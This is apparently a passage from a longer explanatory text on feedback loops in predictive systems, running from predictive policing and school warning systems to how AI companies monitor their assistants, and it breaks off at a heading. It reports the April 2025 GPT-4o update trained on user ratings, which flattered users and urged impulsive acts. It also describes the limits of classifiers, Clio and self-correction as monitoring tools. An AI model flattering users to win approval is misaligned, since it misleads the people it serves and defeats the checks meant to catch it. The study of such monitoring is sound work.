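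Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its forecasts for the targeted areas rose day by day relative to those for the rest of the city.

The Oakland figures came from a simulation that estimated where drug crimes happened from where drug users lived. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, states this assumption openly. PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair objection to applying the Oakland figures to PredPol's customers, but in making it PredPol also concedes that drug-crime data would be unsafe to use.

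Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer patrols either area A or area B each day. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour.

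If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely, so the officer may never learn that the areas are the same. If she finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, area B eventually gets all the patrols, although it would get only 52 percent if patrols were proportional to crime.

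Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since people can report them wherever officers are patrolling. If police gave reports and their own discoveries equal weight, and both matched the true crime rates, the paper's formula would give B 53.6 percent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4. The loop should therefore matter most for offences that police mainly find by looking, such as drug possession, and less for burglaries that victims report. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, it seemed prone to the loop even with many reports.

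One proposed correction is to discount the crimes police discover according to how often they visit each area. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in area A and 10 percent in area B, analysts discard 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. When the crime rates are equal, police find nine times as many crimes in A, but the counts left after discarding are equal. In simulations with Oakland data, this method brought patrols close to the correct split. It may fail if officers overlook more crime in one area than in another, or if residents of some areas are less willing to call the police.

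### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of models that affect their own data, which they call *performative prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D, whichever model an operator chooses. In performative prediction, cases come from D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the outputs of a model with settings θ.

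The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on case Z. Finding the θ with the lowest performative risk is hard because the operator usually doesn't know how the data would change under a model she hasn't tried. In practice she uses one model, collects the data that follow, retrains by fitting the best model to those data, and repeats. If retraining gives her the same model again, the model is *performatively stable*.

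Suppose a bank has two groups of borrowers, and without any forecasts 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would repay. The bank offers better terms to people with higher forecasts, so every four points of forecast above 50 percent raises the chance of repayment by one point, and every four points below lowers it by one point. The bank starts by forecasting 60 percent for the first group, and 62.5 percent repay. It retrains and forecasts 62.5 percent, and then 63.1 percent repay. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 63.3 percent for the first group and 36.7 percent for the second, which match the actual repayment rates.

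Repeated retraining can fail to produce stable forecasts. Suppose an app forecasts whether a road will be jammed. If it forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The operator retrains the app on that outcome and it forecasts no jam, so drivers return and block the road, and the forecasts continue to alternate indefinitely.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

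ε < γ ÷ β

The *sensitivity* ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how steeply the average error rises as the operator moves away from the best model for a given set of data, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or a case changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so convergence is guaranteed when εβ/γ is below one. In the bank example, the distance shrinks to a quarter each time. When εβ/γ is above one, retraining fails to converge in some cases but not all. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

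A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. The bank would have a slightly lower average squared error, 0.230 instead of 0.232, if it forecast 70 and 30 percent. Repayment would then be 65 and 35 percent, so each forecast would be off by five points, but borrowers' behaviour would be easier to predict because the two groups would differ more. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and the most accurate models are close together when the model affects the data only weakly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note that the two can also be far apart, and give methods for reducing the performative risk directly.

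Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model does any good. In the bank example, the stable model lowers repayment in the second group from 40 to 36.7 percent, and the more accurate one lowers it to 35 percent. Both models harm borrowers who were already struggling, and the bank could not detect this from its error rate or its model's stability. Similarly, the officer who always patrols area B finds crime only there, just as her records predict.

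### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

Researchers measured accuracy and effect separately for Wisconsin's school dropout warning system. From 2012, the state used the Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the student's risk low, moderate or high. Schools could look up the results online and decide whom to help. A high-risk label was meant to bring a student tutoring or counselling that would keep them in school and so make the prediction wrong.

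*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The risk labels sorted students well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

The exact scores were less reliable. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 percent, white students scored about 35 percent and non-white students about 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped white students before equally at-risk students of other races.

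To find out whether the labels helped students, the study used a *regression discontinuity*. The state set a cutoff of 78.5 percent and adjusted each score for its margin of error, usually about three points. Students whose adjusted scores fell just below the cutoff were labeled high-risk, and those just above it were labeled moderate-risk. These students should be almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is evidence that the label had an effect.

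Using data on 1,888 students near the cutoff, the study estimated that being labeled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A gain of five points would be roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so the system may have helped a great deal, but the interval also includes no effect. The method measures only the effect of a label near the cutoff, so it can't show what happened to students at much higher risk.

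Little is known about what schools did with the warnings. About two-thirds of districts looked at them regularly, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never told schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. If the labels had no effect, schools may have ignored them or offered help that didn't work.

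Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of Wisconsin's dropouts, and within a school, test scores and other personal details added little to the prediction. They argue that choosing students by their school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores. In The Markup (2023), Perdomo called this a "much more actionable way" of improving graduation. They caution that this may not hold in places that are less segregated by income or have a different geography.

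### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is a *random holdout*. In the ward example, the hospital could keep recording the alarm but hide it from doctors for a random tenth of patients. For every 100 patients who would deteriorate without the alarm, about ten would be in the holdout. If doctors noticed nothing themselves, all ten would deteriorate, and the hospital could check the log and find that the alarm had flagged eight, which is the true sensitivity of 80 percent. The hospital could also measure the alarm's benefit by comparing deterioration rates between the two groups, since only 40 percent of such patients would deteriorate when doctors saw the alarm. The drawback is that six of the ten holdout patients would have been saved if doctors had seen it.

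Doctors who see alarms for some patients may start to watch the others more closely, which would hide part of the alarms' benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. This design needs more patients because those who share a doctor or ward tend to have similar results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial by the US Department of Education that randomly assigned 73 schools, with about 38,000 students, to start using an early warning system or go without one. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in schools with a system, but suspensions and low grades had not changed. A year was too short to tell whether more students would graduate.

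An operator who wants everyone to get the system eventually can introduce it in stages. A hospital with twelve wards might switch on the alarm in three more each month, chosen at random, and compare wards with and without it during the same month. If it switched on all twelve at once and compared the results with the previous year's, it might credit the alarm with the effects of a mild flu season or a new drug. But the comparison ends when the last wards get the alarm. School dropout takes years to observe, so the state would have had to keep some schools waiting for years.

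Lenders can learn about the applicants they would normally refuse by approving a few of them. Suppose a bank requires a 70 percent chance of repayment, and 1,000 applicants score between 60 and 70. The bank approves 100 of them at random and counts each as ten to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. If the model is right, about 35 of the 100 will default, though chance could put the number anywhere from 26 to 44. A much lower number would suggest that the bank is refusing good borrowers. The test doesn't show how applicants who score 30 would behave, and those are the ones the bank would be most reluctant to approve.

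Police could do something similar by choosing some patrols at random. In the urn model, an officer who tossed a coin each day to choose her area would learn the true crime rates. If only some of her patrols were random, she could check the forecasts against what she found on those patrols.

### Estimates without an experiment

Chance sometimes provides a useful comparison. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 percent of defendants while another releases 80 percent. Researchers can start with the people the lenient judge released and remove those the model rates as riskiest, until the rest make up 80 percent of all the defendants that judge saw. If a smaller share of this group missed court dates than of the group the stricter judge released, the model chose better than the stricter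 judge. The comparison works even if both judges relied on things nobody recorded, such as how a defendant behaved in court. But it can't test a model that would release a larger share of defendants than the most lenient judge did.

Other methods adjust for the differences between accepted and refused people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that an exact answer requires two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded details, the decision to accept must have been unrelated to how they would have turned out, and people of every kind must have had some chance of acceptance. If the human decision-maker used unrecorded information, the paper can give only a range of possible answers.

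LendingClub's data violate the second assumption. *Hidden Tails* found 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660, none of which led to a loan. Researchers can extrapolate to these applicants from the pattern at higher scores, but there are no repayment records to check the result against.

Where no outcome records exist, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using expert judgement to fill in the missing labels in cases where experts consistently make the same decision. If experienced loan officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, the operator could record those applicants as likely defaulters. This is reasonable if the officers agree because they know something about who defaults, but the same method would also record a shared prejudice as data.

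For decisions about futile treatment, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This leaves less data, and the doctors may have kept treating those patients because they looked stronger than the rest.

### Is it fair to withhold help in order to learn?

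A holdout deliberately leaves some people without a warning that might have saved them. Trial approvals can also harm people, because the lender expects about a third of those borrowers to default, which could damage their credit records for years. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which presents an algorithm that learns by accepting people and seeing what happens, concedes that this approach might be infeasible where the consequences are serious.

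One reply is that an operator often doesn't know whether the system helps. Wisconsin ran its warnings for about a decade, and researchers still can't rule out that they had no effect. If the state had randomly chosen which schools got the warnings first, no student would have lost anything of proven value. The reply is stronger when there isn't enough help for everyone. If a district can pay for 50 tutors and 100 schools want one, a lottery is at least as fair as most ways of choosing, and it produces a comparison without reducing the number of schools that get help.

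Defenders of holdouts can also point out that going without one harms people. In the ECMO example, the hospital would keep denying transplant patients a treatment that might save them, because nobody would test the prediction. This harm is harder to see than harm to patients in a trial, but it could continue for as long as the hospital used the model.

These arguments are much weaker when people already know that the help works. Prompt antibiotics save lives in sepsis, so no hospital should withhold them to test an alarm. A hospital can instead withhold only the alarm and leave doctors free to treat anyone they are worried about. Even that becomes hard to defend once a trial has shown that the alarm saves lives, so the hospital should decide in advance what result would end the holdout. A bank can reduce the harm of trial approvals by making the loans small and not reporting defaults to credit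 agencies. It should also tell these borrowers that its model predicts a sizeable share of them will struggle to repay, so that they can decide whether to take the risk.

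## How do AI companies learn what their assistants do to people?

A hospital that withholds an alarm from some patients can then count how many patients deteriorate, which is the outcome the alarm predicts. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, has no fixed task and so no single outcome to count. One person asks it to repair a spreadsheet, and another asks whether she should leave her husband. The company may never learn whether the spreadsheet worked. Whether she should leave has no correct answer against which to check the assistant's reply, and whatever follows will happen in her home, perhaps a year later. The person most affected may be her husband, who has never seen the conversation.

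AI companies have little information beyond the conversations themselves, so they rely on indirect signals. Users rate answers and complain about them, software searches conversations for signs of trouble, and researchers survey users or follow them over time. Companies learn of some harms only through news reports or court cases.

### Ratings and the sycophancy episode

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are easy to collect, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the ratings only record whether a person liked an answer when she read it, which may be long before she finds out whether it was good advice.

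In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several *reward signals* score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably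 made matters worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. People seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it on Thursday, April 24, based on the A/B test. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

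The A/B test was a weak check because it counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn approval tends to do well on all three. As in the policing loop, the same kind of data shaped the system and then appeared to confirm that it was working.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added that behaviour problems could block a launch even if the A/B test results were good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but a person can be satisfied for months with an assistant that always tells him he is right.

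Ratings can mislead at other companies too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over their personal decisions. The potential for severe distortion of beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper acknowledges that some people may simply want to be told what to do. But a few users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later said they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic could see this regret only because those users returned to the chat and mentioned it.

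### Complaints and three faults in Claude

Complaints can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss, but they are hard to interpret while a fault affects few people. In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults.

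The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's software sent 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made this error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

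The arithmetic helps explain the slow start. Suppose users complain about 5 percent of normal answers and 20 percent of misrouted ones. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 5 to 5.12 percent, a change too small to notice. If 16 percent are misrouted, it rises to 7.4 percent.

The second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The third was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then choosing among the more likely ones. A mismatch in numerical precision between steps of the calculation had sometimes caused the most likely word to be dropped, so engineers added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding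 a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which now began to affect answers. Whether this fault appeared depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty version could still finish a test task correctly. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on tests with noisy results. Its privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

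User reports did help once the investigation was under way. After reversing the third fault for one model, engineers noticed complaints about another, Opus 3, that fitted the same pattern, and they reversed it there too. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. These tests should catch garbled text, which users also notice. But quality tests and complaints are both unlikely to reveal bad advice that sounds good, since the person who receives it has no reason to object.

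### Classifiers and rare conversations

A *classifier* is software that sorts conversations into categories, such as those that mention suicide and those that don't. It can examine far more conversations than people could read, and it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. In October 2025 OpenAI used automated detection to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The company wrote detailed guides to what conversations showing distress look like, had outside clinicians review the guides, and measured how often such conversations occurred (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The last column below applies the rates to 800 million weekly users, which Sharma and colleagues cite as a minimum for ChatGPT.

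| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The two figures for suicide also measure slightly different things, because the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users counts only explicit ones.

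OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially, and a calculation shows why. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, which is OpenAI's rate of 0.01 percent. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It flags about 1,090 messages, of which about 1,000 are false alarms. The company can correct for this if it knows the false-alarm rate exactly. But if it believes the rate is 1.05 per 1,000 when it is really 1, it will estimate that there were about 44 such messages instead of 100.

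Classifiers also miss things. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases where the company failed to block content because a classifier had rated it less serious than it was.

Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show whether ChatGPT had made any of them ill, because some people in any large population have psychosis or think about suicide, and some of them will mention it to an assistant. OpenAI could measure how the model replied, and it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that broke its guidelines by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the type of distress. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, so their judgments are uncertain. Nobody followed up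 with the users to find out whether better replies had led more of them to get help.

### How Clio works

A classifier finds only what its builders thought to look for. In December 2024 Anthropic described a tool that works in the other direction, by sorting conversations into groups and letting staff see what turns up. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out five steps:

1. For each conversation, the software records a few attributes, which the paper calls *facets*. It can count the number of messages directly. For others, Claude writes a short description, such as "asks for advice about ending a marriage", with instructions to leave out private details.
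2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A standard method called *k-means* then sorts them into a chosen number of groups, by repeatedly assigning each description to the nearest group's centre and recalculating the centres.
3. Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
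4. The software arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map, where they can colour the groups by language, for example, or by how often Claude refused to help.

The software also discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summaries that contain private information. The analysts never see the conversations.

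Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio matched 94 percent of them to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

Clio soon helped investigators find abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these requests broke a rule by itself, but the pattern led investigators to a network of automated accounts producing spam. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's classifiers, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

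Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't observe what happens to people outside the conversation, establish what a user intended or detect rare events. If an assistant gave the same dangerous medical advice to ten people, the minimum group size that protects their privacy could also hide what had happened to them. Claude also judges conversations in which it took part, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

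### What Clio has been used for since

Researchers have since used Clio to study education, health and the economy, and Sharma and colleagues used it in their study of 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups design their own studies in spring 2026. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it had no other say over the findings.

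The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. The results show how much could go wrong but don't measure how often problems occur.

The pilot also showed that results depend on how researchers word their questions, and errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside teams practised on a public collection of chats that they could check, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor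 wording had produced misleading descriptions. The appendix also warns against asking Claude to name a problem in every conversation. Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong, so the results will exaggerate how often the assistant does harm.

### Surveys and long-term studies

Researchers can learn about people's lives outside the conversation only by asking them. Surveys are easy to run, but participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST thought most users would ignore pop-up questions and those who answered would mainly be unhappy. Anthropic also uses Claude to interview volunteers, and says it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use the assistant and compare their views over time. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people are poor judges of what their lives would have been like without an assistant.

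Following people for long enough is also difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37 percent) replied. The study found that sustained use of chatbots as companions predicted lower well-being, with less human contact as a link between the two. The researchers adjusted statistically for dropout, but such adjustments rest on assumptions about those who didn't reply. The study also can't rule out that people turned to chatbots because their lives were already getting worse.

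A randomised experiment can show how AI assistants affect the people who use them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical work, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

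The people who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, with no significant change in their working hours. In their written answers, 7.7 percent mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an assistant. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

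Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This later result is less reliable because 76 percent of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with only 66 percent of the one-day group. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers. They had all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may have chosen not to take part.

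Even so, this is the best evidence so far that everyday use of an assistant can affect people's social lives, and none of the other signals would have detected it. A user who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet, rather than asking a colleague, misses a chat with that colleague. But the user may still give the correct answer a thumbs-up, and no classifier or Clio analysis would find anything wrong with the conversation.

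### Incident reports and lawsuits

Several organisations keep public databases of harm involving AI. These can include harm to people who never used the system, such as someone an assistant made a false statement about. But Rao and colleagues report that each database has its own criteria, that no central body collects reports, and that companies have little incentive to submit them. One workshop participant complained that the incidents recorded depend heavily on news coverage. A dramatic death is therefore much more likely to enter a database than a thousand bad decisions about debt. Small effects spread over many people, like the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured, would never appear as incidents.

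Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a company would not volunteer, because courts can order it to hand over documents and make its staff testify. In the Michigan litigation, testimony revealed that the agency's lawyer had advised against the fraud rules. But someone has to know they were harmed, connect the harm to an assistant, and find the money and time to sue. Court cases can show in detail how one person came to harm, but their number is almost useless for estimating how common such harm is.

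### Who has the information?

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026, is the broadest account of why these signals remain so poor. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report sorts monitoring into six categories. *Functionality* monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and *operational* monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides steady service. *Human factors* covers how people and the system affect each other, including sycophancy. *Security* covers attacks and misuse, *compliance* covers laws and rules, and *large-scale impacts* covers wider effects on human well-being.

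Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published research, so researchers may have neglected them. Participants complained that they lacked agreed standards, reliable labels and often even a clear idea of what to measure. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it, as happened with OpenAI's ratings. They noted that companies want to release products quickly and that customers may not pay for monitoring.

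The information is also split between providers and deployers. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a company's model. The provider knows that it changed the model last Tuesday, but not that most of the chatbot's users are over seventy. The pharmacy knows its customers and hears their complaints, but may not know about the change. To link the complaints to the change, they would have to share records, which can contain personal data that neither may pass on without consent. Contracts that promise business customers privacy can also prevent this. If the provider has published the model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy, it may not even know that the pharmacy is using the model.

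Because of this split, Anthropic's pilot excluded conversations from Team and Enterprise customers and from API customers, who build Claude into their own products. These are the settings where an assistant's output is most likely to affect a customer or patient who never sees the conversation.

Some deployers now have their own analysis tools. Qazinform's *Using Claude at work?* says that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced reports that show employers what their staff use Claude for, what it costs and where it has problems. The software analyses a sample of conversations and groups them by type of work, much as Clio does. Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las empresas que usan Claude ya pueden leer los chats de sus empleados* (2026) adds that the feature is off by default, that employers can attach names to some results, and that the website Futurism criticised it as a way for bosses to watch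 their staff. Anthropic says employers should not use the reports to judge individuals. The reports could help an employer notice that an assistant keeps failing at a task, but they don't include the people affected by the finished work.

### Should governments connect the data?

In *Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should collect these scattered data and link them. The data would cover where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They need to be linked because usage data alone can't show harm, and a rise in harm can't be traced to a model without data on where and how it is used. The paper draws on the example of other industries that already share information this way.

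Suppose a company releases a new model in half of a country's regions a month before the rest, choosing the regions at random. The health ministry could compare emergency visits for mental illness between the two halves, but only if it knew when each region got the model. The company could not make the comparison itself because it has no access to the hospital records.

People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and may object to a government having access to those records. Removing names is not enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still identify someone. Summaries are safer, but researchers disagree about how safe. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify anyone from the summaries in its pilot, and the team failed. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered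 medical histories from up to 65 percent of the artificial patient conversations they targeted in their own copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial College audit assumed too weak an attacker and that only formal mathematical guarantees of privacy are enough. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult in practice to be worth the effort.

The regional comparison avoids much of this dispute because no conversation has to leave the company. The ministry needs only release dates, the number of users in each region and its own hospital totals. But totals can miss small effects. If a new model sent an extra 50 people to hospital in regions that normally see 20,000 such visits a month, the rise would be smaller than the normal monthly variation. To find those 50 people, somebody would have to link individual patients to their conversations, which the privacy objection is meant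 to prevent.

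## How far can a system detect its own errors?

Tracing an assistant's effects through hospital records or long surveys is slow, expensive and intrusive. Software can look for errors far more cheaply, for example by having a language model reread its answer or another model grade it. This is *self-observation*, in which the system, or an operator who uses only the system's own data and models, looks for the system's mistakes. It can find many of them, but four problems limit it. Some outcomes never reach the system. A checker that learned from the same data tends to make the same mistakes. A model's account of its own workings may be false. The operator may also have reasons not to look for mistakes.

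### What never enters the records

Every loan a bank refuses leaves a gap in its records, and gaps can also arise by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The filters' own log could not have exposed the gap, because unexamined chats raise no alarm, just like harmless ones.

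Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who studied how systems observe and regulate themselves, demonstrated this kind of gap in his lecture *On Constructing a Reality* (1973). The reader closes one eye, stares at a star on the page and moves the page until a black dot beside the star vanishes, because the dot's image has fallen on the part of the retina that has no light receptors. Von Foerster stressed that people do not see a dark patch where the dot was, so nothing seems to be missing.

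The sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied the idea to social systems such as law and science in *Ecological Communication* (1986). In his account, to observe something is to draw a distinction and mark one side of it, as a court does when it calls an act legal or illegal. While the court is using that distinction, it can't also ask whether the distinction suits the dispute. Another observer can ask, but only by using a different distinction, which gives that observer a blind spot too.

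Operators who lack labels usually know it and can pay for some. Luhmann's version adds the case where an operator's categories leave out a possibility but the records still look complete. Michigan's questionnaire, for example, had no category for claimants who were entitled to the money. The agency could have made the software much better at telling fraud from mistakes without ever finding those claimants.

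The idea doesn't provide error rates, and it doesn't imply that self-correction is impossible, since Luhmann allowed that a system can return to its earlier observations with a different distinction. Experiments are needed to measure how well language models do this.

### Rereading an answer

In early experiments, self-correction made models less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, look for problems in their answers, and then improve them. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of correction and 89 percent after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent, probably because the instruction to find problems pushed it to abandon correct answers.

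Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent, but an operator who already has the correct answers has little need for self-correction.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors in models' own answers and in users' messages. The 14 models it tested, none of them built for long reasoning, failed on average to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the same errors came from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix the mistakes but did not use it, perhaps because they had learned from polished human writing, in which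 people rarely stop to correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported more positive results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. When they inserted errors into the written reasoning of a range of openly available models, the models often recovered, sometimes without mentioning the error.

Reasoning models have since made the 2023 results mostly outdated. Developers train these models on problems that have checkable answers, such as maths and programming problems, and reward correct answers. A model that checks its work gets more answers right, so training reinforces this habit. Current models routinely notice a mistake partway through a calculation and start again.

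Such training depends on a reliable external check, which is available for proofs and computer programs but not for advice about a marriage. It also helps more with slips than with false information the model has learned. A model that multiplies two numbers wrongly can repeat the calculation and detect that the results differ. If it learned the wrong dose of a drug from its training data, it may give the same dose every time, and rereading the answer will only make the dose look better supported.

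### Asking another model
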